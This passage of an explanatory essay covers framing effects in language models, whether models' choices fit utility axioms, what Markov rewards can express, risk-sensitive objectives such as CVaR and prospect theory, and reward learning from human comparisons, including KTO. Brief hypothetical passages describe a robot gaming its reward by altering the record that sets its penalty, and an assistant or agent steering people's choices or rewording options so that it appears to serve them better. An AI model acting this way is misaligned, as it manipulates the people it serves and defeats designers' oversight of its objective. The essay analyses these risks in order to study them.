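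Telling the model to ignore the wording worked less well. Zhang and colleagues instructed it to identify both probabilities and base its advice on them, whether the user described the outcome positively or negatively. The recommendation still changed in 22.8% of cases. Chandramouli and Gernand's cards also gave both the kept and lost amounts, but the original wording stayed in the prompt, and large gaps remained in two models. Replacing a one-sided description therefore seems more reliable than adding to it.

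Converting between gain and loss wording is easy when a user gives the probability of one outcome of a yes-or-no event, since the probability of the other is 100% minus that figure. It is harder when a user says only that a programme will save 200 people, because the conversion also depends on how many people are at risk and whether 200 is an exact figure. Zhang and colleagues tested the remedy on three models and measured only whether the advice was consistent.

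### Do a model's choices fit a utility function?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to infer utility functions from various models' choices. A utility function can represent those choices only if they are coherent. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested models' coherence with questions based on the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, including independence. The score was the share of decisions that satisfied the axioms.

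Models of all families and sizes tested scored consistently higher when they reasoned before answering. Tak and colleagues conclude that models that don't reason first often fail even basic requirements of rationality, so it makes little sense to estimate their utilities. The team continued with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in its reasoning mode.

When this model chose between a certain gain and a gamble, it almost always took the option with the higher average payoff. Its fitted utility was close to linear in money, and it weighted probabilities close to their stated values. It also showed little loss aversion in bets that mixed gains and losses. An agent with exactly linear utility and undistorted probabilities satisfies independence and would take the riskier lottery in both of Allais's choices. Ge and colleagues' gambles can't test loss aversion in the same way, because every option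 contained only gains or only losses, so λ cancels out.

Other choices fitted the theory less well. The model named lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, the opposite of the usual human pattern. It strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one. It also required less compensation for longer delays than for shorter ones, although the larger Qwen3-8B required more. When told to imagine being mildly afraid, Qwen3-4B refused every gamble, however favourable. When told to imagine being angry, it accepted more gambles, including some with a lower average payoff than the certain amount. These instructions lowered its score on the axioms only slightly.

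Some answers may not express a preference. In a sample that Tak and colleagues reprint, a model had to choose between receiving 20 dollars and 30 dollars. In its written reasoning, the model noted that an AI cannot receive money, considered whether the question was a test, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent". It then chose the 30 dollars. A low score may therefore reflect a model's uncertainty about the role it should play, as well as incoherent values.

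A model can score high on the axioms and still show framing effects, because the axioms don't include description invariance, the requirement that rewording the same options leaves choices unchanged. It could satisfy the axioms perfectly when the options are worded as gains and again when they are worded as losses, but use a different utility function each time.

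## Which preferences can a reward function express?

A reward function can express a designer's preferences over an agent's results only if those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom about time. The Allais pattern violates independence, one of the first four. A designer whose preferences follow that pattern must override them, have the agent track more information, or train it on something other than expected return.

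### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. If this "reward hypothesis" is true, reinforcement learning can in principle handle any goal.

Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is a fixed rule for choosing an action in each state, the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that the designer can give the agent a reward of +1 for the action the rule prescribes and −1 for any other. But a designer who can do that already knows how the agent should act.

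In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) instead treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories, where a history is the sequence of the agent's observations and actions. This ranking includes mediocre and bad results as well as the best one. Skalse and Abate (2024) defend a similar choice in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, arguing that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the rewards must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

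If the ranking satisfies the four axioms, every history has a utility. The designer could then reward each step by how much it changes the utility, but calculating that change may require the complete history. Engineers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step.

### A fifth axiom, about time

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if they also satisfy "temporal γ-indifference". Under this axiom, putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1.

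Suppose a delivery robot has an equal chance of a good day, when it delivers its parcel, and a bad day, when it loses the parcel. It must also spend ten minutes charging before one of the two. If γ(t) is 1, the designer must not care which day starts with the charging. If γ(t) is 0.9, delaying the good day is worse than delaying the bad one. The designer must then be indifferent between these two lotteries:

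- a 10/19 chance of a delayed good day, otherwise a prompt bad day
- a 10/19 chance of a delayed bad day, otherwise a prompt good day

When all five axioms hold, the utility of a step t followed by a history h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. The preferences determine everything about the rewards except their unit.

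Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from a weaker requirement, that the past should not affect how an agent ranks its possible futures. They obtain the same formula, but with γ(t) replaced by a multiplier m(t) that can be any positive number. Suppose the robot can sign a contract with a hospital, after which every delivery counts double. The contract doesn't change how the robot ranks later plans, so the requirement holds with a multiplier of 2. A fixed reward for signing couldn't replace the multiplier, because the contract is worth more before ten deliveries than before one.

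A plain sum of rewards needs a stronger condition, additivity, which implies that the agent can improve each part of a run without considering the rest. Bowling and colleagues show that additivity corresponds to γ(t) = 1 at every step. The hospital contract violates both additivity and their fifth axiom, which rules out multipliers above 1.

### Caution about a total

Even a designer who accepts independence may want something that step-by-step rewards can't express. Suppose the designer's utility is the square root of the number of parcels the robot delivers in a day. The robot's last job offers 3 parcels for certain or an 80% chance of 4. If the robot has delivered nothing so far, the certain option is better (an expected utility of 1.73 against 1.60). If it has already delivered 10 parcels, the gamble is slightly better (3.63 against 3.61). The right choice depends on the earlier total,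 which a reward based only on the current step doesn't take into account.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their returns can differ only in zero point and unit. A designer therefore can't replace the return with its logarithm, or with any other standard cautious utility, by rewriting the rewards. Rewriting them can work in a particular environment where many runs never occur, but the designer would have to know that environment in detail, and the new rewards might fail elsewhere.

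Adding the running total to the agent's state solves this problem, because the final choice can then depend on the total. The Allais pattern is harder to accommodate.

### A robot whose designer has Allais preferences

The robot now has a job on a road that has a 25% chance of being clear. If the road is clear, the robot can take a safe route and be certain of delivering 3 parcels, or take a risky route with an 80% chance of delivering 4 and a 20% chance of delivering none. If the road is blocked, the robot delivers nothing, but on a "covered" job a human courier delivers 3 parcels instead.

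| Job | Certain route | Risky route |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 3 parcels for certain | 20% chance of 4, 75% chance of 3, 5% chance of none |
| Uncovered | 25% chance of 3, 75% chance of none | 20% chance of 4, 80% chance of none |

The designer prefers the certain route on the covered job, because it guarantees a delivery, and the risky route on the uncovered job. Let R₀, R₃ and R₄ be the returns for delivering none, 3 and 4 parcels. In both jobs the certain route is ahead by

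0.25 × R₃ − 0.20 × R₄ − 0.05 × R₀

so, as in Allais's own problem, no choice of numbers can reproduce both preferences.

### Holding the robot to independence

The simplest solution is to make the robot take the same route on both jobs. If each parcel earns a reward of 1, the robot takes the risky route both times and delivers an average of 0.05 more parcels per job than it would on the certain route. If the designer lowers the reward for 4 parcels to 3.5, the robot takes the certain route both times. Standard algorithms work in either case, and learning that the road is clear never gives the robot a reason to change its plan.

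The drawback is that the robot goes against the designer's wishes on one of the jobs. How much this matters depends on whether the Allais pattern is a mistake. Bowling and colleagues respond to the evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from how they pursue them. On that view, a designer can ask for consistent behaviour without having always behaved consistently. This reply doesn't help a designer who has thought about the two jobs and still wants a different route for each.

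Independence also rules out some ordinary engineering requirements. Suppose the designer wants as many parcels delivered as possible, provided the chance of a collision is at most 10%. A plan that delivers 4 parcels with a 20% chance of collision breaks this limit, so a safe plan that delivers 3 is better. Now suppose that, under either plan, a coin toss keeps the robot at the depot half the time. The first plan's collision risk falls to 10%, which is acceptable, and it delivers 2 parcels on average, against 1.5 for the safe plan, so the ranking reverses. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that constraints on averages can violate independence and continuity.

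### Recording what was certain

The designer could instead record in the robot's state whether the job was covered, and penalise the robot for delivering nothing on a covered job. With a reward of 1 per parcel and a penalty of 2, the covered job is worth 3 by the certain route and 3.05 − 0.05 × 2 = 2.95 by the risky one. The two routes for the uncovered job are still worth 0.75 and 0.80. The robot now makes both of the designer's choices while maximising expected return.

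But the robot may then try to change the record. Once it knows the road is clear, it no longer needs the courier. The certain route is then worth 3 and the risky route 3.2 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. If cancelling the courier also removes the penalty, the risky route is worth 3.2, so the robot gains by cancelling first. The designer has to record the initial cover and prevent the robot from changing that record.

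Another drawback is that the designer must know which results were certain, which depends on what could have happened as well as on what did. Skalse and Abate call such tasks "modal". One of their examples is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. They prove that an ordinary reward function can match any such task in a given environment. But no single reward function matches it in every environment, unless the dependence on what is possible makes no real difference. If the town built a second bridge, the designer might have to work out again which deliveries were guaranteed.

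A record can also make the right policy optimal without reproducing the objective's full ranking of policies. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If its objective is the average total minus a large penalty for variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. To do this, it must remember the first result. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and solve it by adding information to the state. However, a penalty on variance also conflicts with independence, so no record of the run's own events will make expected return rank every policy as this objective does.

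### Training on the worst cases

The remaining option is to change what the agent maximises. A common choice in finance and engineering is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst part of the distribution. CVaR at a level of 20% is the average return over the worst fifth of cases.

On the covered job, the certain route has a CVaR of 3. The worst fifth of cases on the risky route consists of the 5% with no parcels and another 15% with 3, so its CVaR is 0.15 × 3 / 0.20 = 2.25. On the uncovered job, both routes have a CVaR of 0, because at least three quarters of cases end with no delivery. CVaR alone therefore reproduces the first preference but not the second. It also depends only on the worst fifth of cases, so the uncovered routes would still have equal CVaRs if the risky one had a 20% chance of delivering 400 parcels.

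Averaging the CVaR with the ordinary expected return reproduces both preferences. The covered routes are then worth 3 and 2.65, and the uncovered ones 0.375 and 0.40. Subtracting a constant from every return lowers all four values by the same amount, so the choice of zero point still doesn't affect the preferences if all runs have the same length.

### Prospect theory as an objective

The zero does matter if the objective is cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) applies it to the total reward of a run. The designer chooses a reference point, a value function for gains and losses, and a weighting function for probabilities. CVaR is a special case in which the weighting function has a jump or a sharp break.

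Suppose the robot knows the road is clear and the reference point is zero. The table gives the value of each route with the 1992 parameters, before and after the designer subtracts 4 from every return.

| Returns | Certain route | Risky route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4 | 2.63 | 2.06 | Certain |
| −1 for certain, or a 20% chance of −4 | −2.25 | −1.96 | Risky |

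An agent that maximises expected return takes the risky route in both rows, because that route's expected return is 0.2 higher in each. The prospect-theory agent changes its choice because the 3 parcels are a gain in the first row and a shortfall of 1 in the second. The designer could prevent this by also lowering the reference point by 4. The reference point is therefore part of the objective, and an engineer who shifts the rewards without adjusting it changes the robot's goal.

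Lepel and Barakat trained such an agent to choose between 2 for certain and an even chance of 5 or nothing, and then reversed the signs. It learned to take the certain gain and to gamble on the loss. An ordinary agent did the opposite, and one with a risk-averse exponential utility took the certain option both times. The result confirms that one fixed objective can produce both attitudes to risk. It is not a framing effect, because the reference point stayed at zero and only the lotteries changed.

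### A plan the robot wants to abandon

Before an uncovered job, the prospect-theory robot prefers to plan for the risky route, because a 20% chance of 4 parcels has a value of 0.88 and a 25% chance of 3 has a value of 0.76. Once the robot finds the road clear, the certain route has a value of 2.63 and the risky one 2.06, so it now prefers the certain route. If it switches, it carries out the plan it ranked lower at the start. The mixture of CVaR and expected return has the same problem. It gives the risky route 0.40 and the certain route 0.375 beforehand, but 1.6 and 3 once the road is clear.

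A designer can avoid this by training a complete policy and not letting the robot reconsider during the run. The robot then behaves like the resolute agent that no trader could exploit.

Some algorithms instead apply prospect theory separately at each step, so that a plan that looks best at the start still looks best later. But then a lottery's value depends on how many steps it is split into. The 20% chance of 4 parcels has a value of 0.88 as one lottery, but only 0.60 if the robot applies the weighting function to the 80% and the 25% separately. The step-by-step robot therefore takes the certain route on both jobs and loses the preference that led the designer to give up expected return.

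### What recent algorithms can do

Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the immediate reward and the value of the next state, so an agent can work backwards from the end of a task. The prospect-theory value of a whole run can't be split this way, so Lepel and Barakat train the policy directly. Their algorithm samples complete runs, sorts their returns to estimate how likely each level of return is, and makes the actions in a run more or less probable according to the run's weighted value. They prove that the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer improve it, though it may not be the best policy overall. In grids of increasing size, the algorithm scaled better than an earlier method that used only estimates of the objective's value.

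The best policy may also need to be random. Suppose one route has a 50% chance of delivering 2 parcels and another has a 10% chance of delivering 5. With the 1992 parameters, both have a value of about 0.77. Choosing between them by coin toss gives a 25% chance of 2 parcels and a 5% chance of 5. This mixture has a value of 0.89 because the weighting function inflates the small chance of 5. Under expected utility, a mixture is never better than both of its parts. Lepel and Barakat also show that the agent may need to remember its accumulated reward, but needs nothing else beyond the current state and the time.

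*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the first algorithms that calculate the best prospect-theory value to any chosen precision in tasks with no time limit. The algorithms work out which lotteries over final results the agent can bring about, then search for the best one. The search can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

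In their example, a person has a coupon for one of two bets. The safe bet has a 95% chance of winning 20 euros. The risky one has a 51% chance of winning 50 euros, a 44% chance of losing 5 and a 5% chance of no change. The risky bet has the higher average (23.3 euros against 19), but the safe one has a slightly higher value under prospect theory (11.07 against 10.19). With two coupons, taking the risky bet twice is best by expected value, while taking one of each is best under prospect theory, so, as with Buchak's rule, the agent can't value each bet separately.

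*Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (2025) covers related objectives that reweight probabilities but have no reference point. According to Lepel and Barakat, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of sampled runs needed by about 8 with that method and by about 16 with theirs, though the two guarantees are for different objectives. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) covers objectives with diminishing returns to how often the agent visits each state. Its learner tries a series of policies and then picks one at random, because under such objectives a mixture of policies is at least as good as the average of the individual policies. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), agents in repeated games learn the payoffs of their strategies by Q-learning and then choose strategies by prospect-theory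 value.

### Caution without a new objective

A designer who mainly wants an agent to avoid disaster may not need any of these objectives. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) studied an ordinary agent that maximises expected return in an environment with a state of ruin it can never recover from.

In one setting, a safe action always gained 1 unit, while a risky one had a 65% chance of gaining 24 and otherwise lost 30. The risky action gained 5.1 on average, but the agent played safe whenever a loss of 30 would ruin it. In another setting, the safe action lost 16, while the risky one lost 18 on average but had a 40% chance of gaining 30. Near ruin, the agent took the risky action because the safe one would only have delayed ruin briefly. Far from ruin in the first setting, the drop in the agent's prospects after a loss was 2.23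 times the rise after a win. This is close to the classic estimate of 2.25 for people, but the ratio depends on the chosen probabilities, payoffs and discount factor.

This agent shows a pattern of caution and risk-taking like that of prospect theory, even though it has a linear reward and no reference point. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that an agent has an unusual objective. This agent still satisfies independence over complete runs and could not reproduce the designer's preferences about the two delivery jobs.

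### Goals that can't be compared

Completeness, the first of the four axioms, also excludes some goals. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that values such as happiness and justice may have no common measure, while a reward function must put all results on one scale. The robot's designer may think that neither reaching a patient two minutes sooner nor protecting another patient's privacy is better, but also not think they are equally good. Giving both the same reward would treat them as equal. Abel and colleagues recommend that designers know what the axioms exclude and consider other ways of stating goals, but they don't argue for abandoning rewards.

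Using several reward functions allows such gaps, but the agent then needs a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can reproduce the combined ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, a single reward function can't put safety strictly before speed or rank policies by how well they do on the goal they serve worst.

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective according to which rankings of policies each can express. Four of them correspond closely to the options for the delivery robot.

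| Form of objective | What it ranks policies by | Can it match the designer on both jobs? |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of rewards for single steps | Only if the state includes a record of the cover |
| Reward machine | The same, with rewards that depend on a small memory | Yes, if the robot observes the cover and the machine remembers it |
| Function of the run | Expected value of a number given to each complete run | Yes, if the run includes whether the job was covered |
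| Function of the lottery over runs | Any feature of the whole distribution | Yes, without a record |

The most general forms can express everything the others can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical method can optimise them in general. None of the more manageable forms can express everything that the rest of them can. For example, reward machines can express tasks that long-run average rewards can't, and vice versa.

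## What happens when an objective is learned from people whose choices depend on wording?

A reward learned from people's choices also picks up the effects of the wording they saw, and we can't separate those effects from what people value using the choices alone. This matters for language models because their designers usually show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the replies, rather than write a reward function by hand.

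### From comparisons to a reward

The standard way to fit the reward is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a value r, and the probability that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their values:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Turned around, the difference in value equals the log-odds of the choice:

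r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

If half the people choose A, the difference is 0. If 73% do, it is about 1, and if 88% do, about 2. The formula fixes only differences, so the zero of the scale is again arbitrary. It also can't distinguish a group whose members all lean slightly towards A from one in which most firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers use the formula. They train a separate network, the reward model, to give each answer a reward, r, that makes the observed choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to maximise this reward minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty.

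### The disease problem as training data

The table applies the formula to the results of Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem. It shows what a learner would infer from different mixtures of the "saved" and "die" wordings if it recorded only the programmes and the choices.

| Comparisons in the training data | Chose the sure programme | Inferred advantage of the sure programme |
|---|---|---|
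| All "saved" | 72% | 0.94 |
| 80% "saved", 20% "die" | 62% | 0.49 |
| Half and half | 47% | −0.12 |
| 20% "saved", 80% "die" | 32% | −0.75 |
| All "die" | 22% | −1.27 |

If the learner pools the two groups' answers equally, it infers near-indifference between the programmes, which neither group expressed. The inferred preference reverses when 56% of the questions use the "saved" wording, so whoever writes the questionnaire can decide which programme the learner favours.

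Training can turn near-indifference into a clear preference. Suppose a language model originally recommends each programme half the time, and β is 0.1. If the inferred advantage of the sure programme is −0.12, the trained model recommends that programme only 23% of the time. It would recommend the sure programme almost always if trained on the "saved" data alone, and almost never if trained on the "die" data alone.

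A reward model that also takes the wording as input can learn a separate value for each description, 0.94 for one and −1.27 for the other, instead of pooling them. This fits the data much better. The usual measure of error, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual choice), is 0.693 for a coin toss, 0.691 for the pooled model and 0.560 for the model that uses the wording. But a language model trained on that reward would give opposite advice to two users who described the same problem differently. Choosing the reward model that best predicts people's choices can therefore preserve the framing effect.

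### Two equations and three unknowns

Suppose that people have a single underlying preference v for the sure programme, and that each wording adds its own push, s for "saved" and d for "die". The data then give two equations:

v + s = 0.94

v + d = −1.27

The difference between the pushes must be 2.21, but v can be any number.

| Assumption | Preference v | Push from "saved" | Push from "die" |
|---|---|---|---|
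| The "saved" wording shows what people want | 0.94 | 0 | −2.21 |
| The "die" wording shows what people want | −1.27 | 2.21 | 0 |
| The pushes are equal and opposite | −0.16 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Both wordings hide a strong preference for the sure programme | 3.00 | −2.06 | −4.27 |

All four rows predict the same choices. Description invariance doesn't determine which row is correct, because it requires v to be the same under both wordings but doesn't specify what v is.

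Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They divide a person's behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", the rule, including any biases, that turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Observing the person in more situations doesn't necessarily help, since a planner can account for their behaviour in those too.

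Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and follows fixed habits.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions they take, and succeeds every time.
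- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and fails every time.

An implausible explanation of a person's choices, such as one that treats every choice as fully rational, can need little more than a description of the behaviour. A believable explanation also has to specify how strong every bias is and when it operates, so it is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. Reversing both the reward (what the person wants) and the planner (how they act on it) predicts the same behaviour and leaves the length almost unchanged, so choosing the simplest explanation can't even separate a person's values from their opposite.

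They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which it cannot get from behaviour alone. Evidence about how a person decides can help. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing as if his hand were even stronger. She may want to win money or to flatter Bob by losing to him. If she judged her chances from the cards, she expected to win and probably wanted the money. If she relied on Bob's confidence, she expected to lose and probably wanted to flatter him. Similarly, evidence that readers of the "saved" wording overlook the 400 deaths would be a reason to discount their answers, but only on the assumption that people want those deaths to count.

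### When the learner can choose the words

An assistant that describes the options to people can also influence the answers it learns from. If it treated support for the sure programme as evidence of its value, it could appear to serve people better just by switching from the "die" wording to the "saved" wording.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how an agent might gain from changing people's choices even if it doubts that the new choices express what they want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving a person alone is worth 10 by their present values. The agent could instead steer them towards something much easier to provide, which would be worth 100 if they wanted it and 6 if they didn't. If the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that they really want it, steering has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7. The agent therefore steers them, because 10.7 is more than the 10 it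 expects from leaving them alone.

### How far a wrong model of choice can mislead

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistaken assumptions about people still lead to the right reward. One common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which says that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. For a single choice between two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with an extra number for how consistently the person chooses.

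A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if its sole mistake is about how decisive people are. A wording that only made people less decisive would therefore do no harm. The learner can still identify the best policies if, in every situation, people choose the best action more often than any other. The 1981 answers break even that weaker condition, because the majority switched programmes when the wording changed. If one programme is better, the majority was wrong under one of the wordings. If the two are equally good, neither wording should have produced a majority. A learner that assumes people always choose perfectly cannot tolerate any error in that assumption.

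These results treat an inferred reward as either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the error on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. They proved that for a wide class of models, including Boltzmann rationality, an arbitrarily small difference in behaviour can correspond to an error close to 1. For example, when people choose between two programmes, the learner's ranking reverses if the share choosing the sure one falls from 50.1% to 49.9%. Pooling the choices made under the two wordings produces close to an even split.

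A small mistake about how much people discount the future can be just as serious. A learner that assumes γ = 0.90 can't detect a potential-based shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), in the reward, however large the potential Φ is. If the person's true discount factor is 0.91, the term no longer cancels, leaving a difference of 0.01Φ(s′) at each step, which can outweigh the rest of the reward.

Both theorems are about the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee but don't predict the typical error. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of the problems, provided the set still includes the true one. Narrower mistakes can also be easier to bound. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that is unsure what happened in the runs people compared. It shows how the learner's mistaken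 beliefs add a separate term to the error of a Bradley-Terry estimate, besides the usual error from having too few comparisons.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh and colleagues built a version of prospect theory into a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer, such as a thumbs-up from a user. The main alternative in 2024 was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of answers without training a separate reward model.

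For each answer, KTO calculates an implied reward:

r = ln(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model)

The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers that the model in training would give to the same prompt. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has moved from the original. The value of an answer is then

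v = σ(β(r − z₀)) if people labelled it good

v = σ(β(z₀ − r)) if people labelled it bad

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), and training raises the average value. With β = 0.1 and z₀ = 2, an answer with r = 10 has a value of 0.69 if it is good and 0.31 if it is bad. If the model raises r crudely, by moving away from the original in every respect, z₀ rises as well and it gains nothing.

KTO's value curve flattens in both directions, as in prospect theory, so answers far from the reference point have little influence. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but the model may also fail to learn from difficult examples. KTO leaves out probability weighting and has no loss aversion by default. For most tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, which if anything reverses loss aversion. They also think the value function for judging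 text is almost certainly different from the one for money gambles.

KTO does not correct framing effects in the labels, because its reference point depends on the two models and not on what the rater read. When raters disagree about two answers, KTO with equal weights favours the majority. In the evenly pooled disease data, 53% chose the gamble. If 60% of the questions had used the "saved" wording, 52% would have chosen the sure programme, so KTO would have favoured it.

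Comparisons cannot supply the missing reference point either. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities and the best policy unchanged, but changes the prospect-theory values if the reference point stays fixed. A rater who thinks both answers are good can make the same comparison as a rater who thinks both are bad.

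### What KTO improved, and how it has fared

In the 2024 experiments, KTO matched or exceeded DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score from 40.0% to 53.5%. Removing the reference point lowered the KTO score to 49.5%. Another model still did better with KTO than with DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples.

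Later comparisons are less favourable to KTO. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models of several sizes with the same data and software. On the same kind of mathematics problems, KTO scored higher than DPO with 1.5 billion parameters (51.2% against 49.1%) but lower with 7 billion (80.2% against 83.9%). None of the DPO variants Li tested, including KTO, was significantly better than the original. The training pairs came from models' own attempts at the problems, so the study did not test how well KTO fits human judgement. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also reports a higher score for its own method than for KTO, which it describes as effective but in need of extra tuning.

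KTO is still used where its simpler labels help. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for large collections of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, especially when one rating is much more common than the other or the labels are unreliable. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factually accurate.

Two of KTO's creators have since added a form of probability weighting. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) found that KTO, DPO and a third method all worked better with fresh answers from the model being trained than with a fixed set. Models trained on fresh answers were 1.3 to 1.6 times as likely to win comparisons with a leading model. When the fixed data were good, the researchers closed this gap by regularly updating the reference model, against which the training model is compared, and limiting how far each word's probability could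 differ between the two. The second change approximates the way people misjudge probabilities, but most of the improvement came from the first. Similar changes helped with mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong, so the benefit may not depend on matching human perception. The researchers acknowledge that they are assuming prospect theory can be applied to text.

All these experiments compare training methods without varying the rating question. To measure the effect of wording, researchers could randomly assign raters to two versions of the question, train a model on each set of answers, and compare the models' advice. Replacing the raters with a language model wouldn't avoid the problem. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) found that minor changes to a prompt often reverse language models' choices.

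### Better ways to ask

Developers can try to reduce the effect of wording when they collect people's answers, but every method relies on an assumption about what people really want.

| Method | Assumption about people's true preferences |
|---|---|
| Ask in several wordings and average | They lie midway between the answers to the chosen wordings |
| Show both descriptions at once | They are what people choose with both descriptions in view |
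| Model the bias and subtract it | They are what remains after removing a bias measured elsewhere |
| Let people revise inconsistent answers | They are what people endorse after seeing the conflict |

Averaging is the easiest method, but its result depends on which wordings the developers include and how they average them. Pooling the 1981 answers gives −0.12, while averaging the two log-odds gives −0.16. Its main benefit is that it exposes the problem. A gap of 2.21 between two wordings is a reason not to rely on the comparison, and developers who used only one wording would not have seen it.

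Showing both descriptions has better support. In DeKay's 2026 experiment, the original style of description gave the sure option an advantage of 1.16 under the gain wording and 0.10 under the loss wording. With complete descriptions of both options, the advantages were 1.10 and 0.62, so people clearly favoured the sure option under either wording. But a fuller description can have its own effect, as it did in Gaines's pandemic survey.

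To model the bias, developers need questions whose right answer they already know. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour relates to reward from people's behaviour on tasks with known rewards. Suppose that on such tasks the "saved" wording pushed people towards the sure option by 1.50 and the "die" wording pushed them away from it by 0.71. Subtracting these invented figures from the 1981 results gives a preference of −0.56 under both wordings, in favour of the gamble. If the two results had differed, that would have shown that the bias measured on the known tasks did not carry over to the 1981 questions. Agreement is weaker evidence that it did carry over, because both measurements could be wrong by the same amount.

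Letting people revise leaves the decision to them, but some people keep both answers even after seeing the conflict, as many did with the sure-thing principle. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so the way developers point out a conflict may influence how people resolve it. Revision also complicates the modelling. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning people's errors assume behaviour stays the same over time, which is untrue of someone who is changing their mind.

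If developers can't defend any of these assumptions, they can keep the whole range of answers instead of a single number. The range for the 1981 problem, −1.27 to 0.94, includes zero, so the learner should not recommend either programme on this evidence. For DeKay's complete descriptions, the whole range, 0.62 to 1.10, favours the sure option, so the learner can act on it without deciding which wording to trust.
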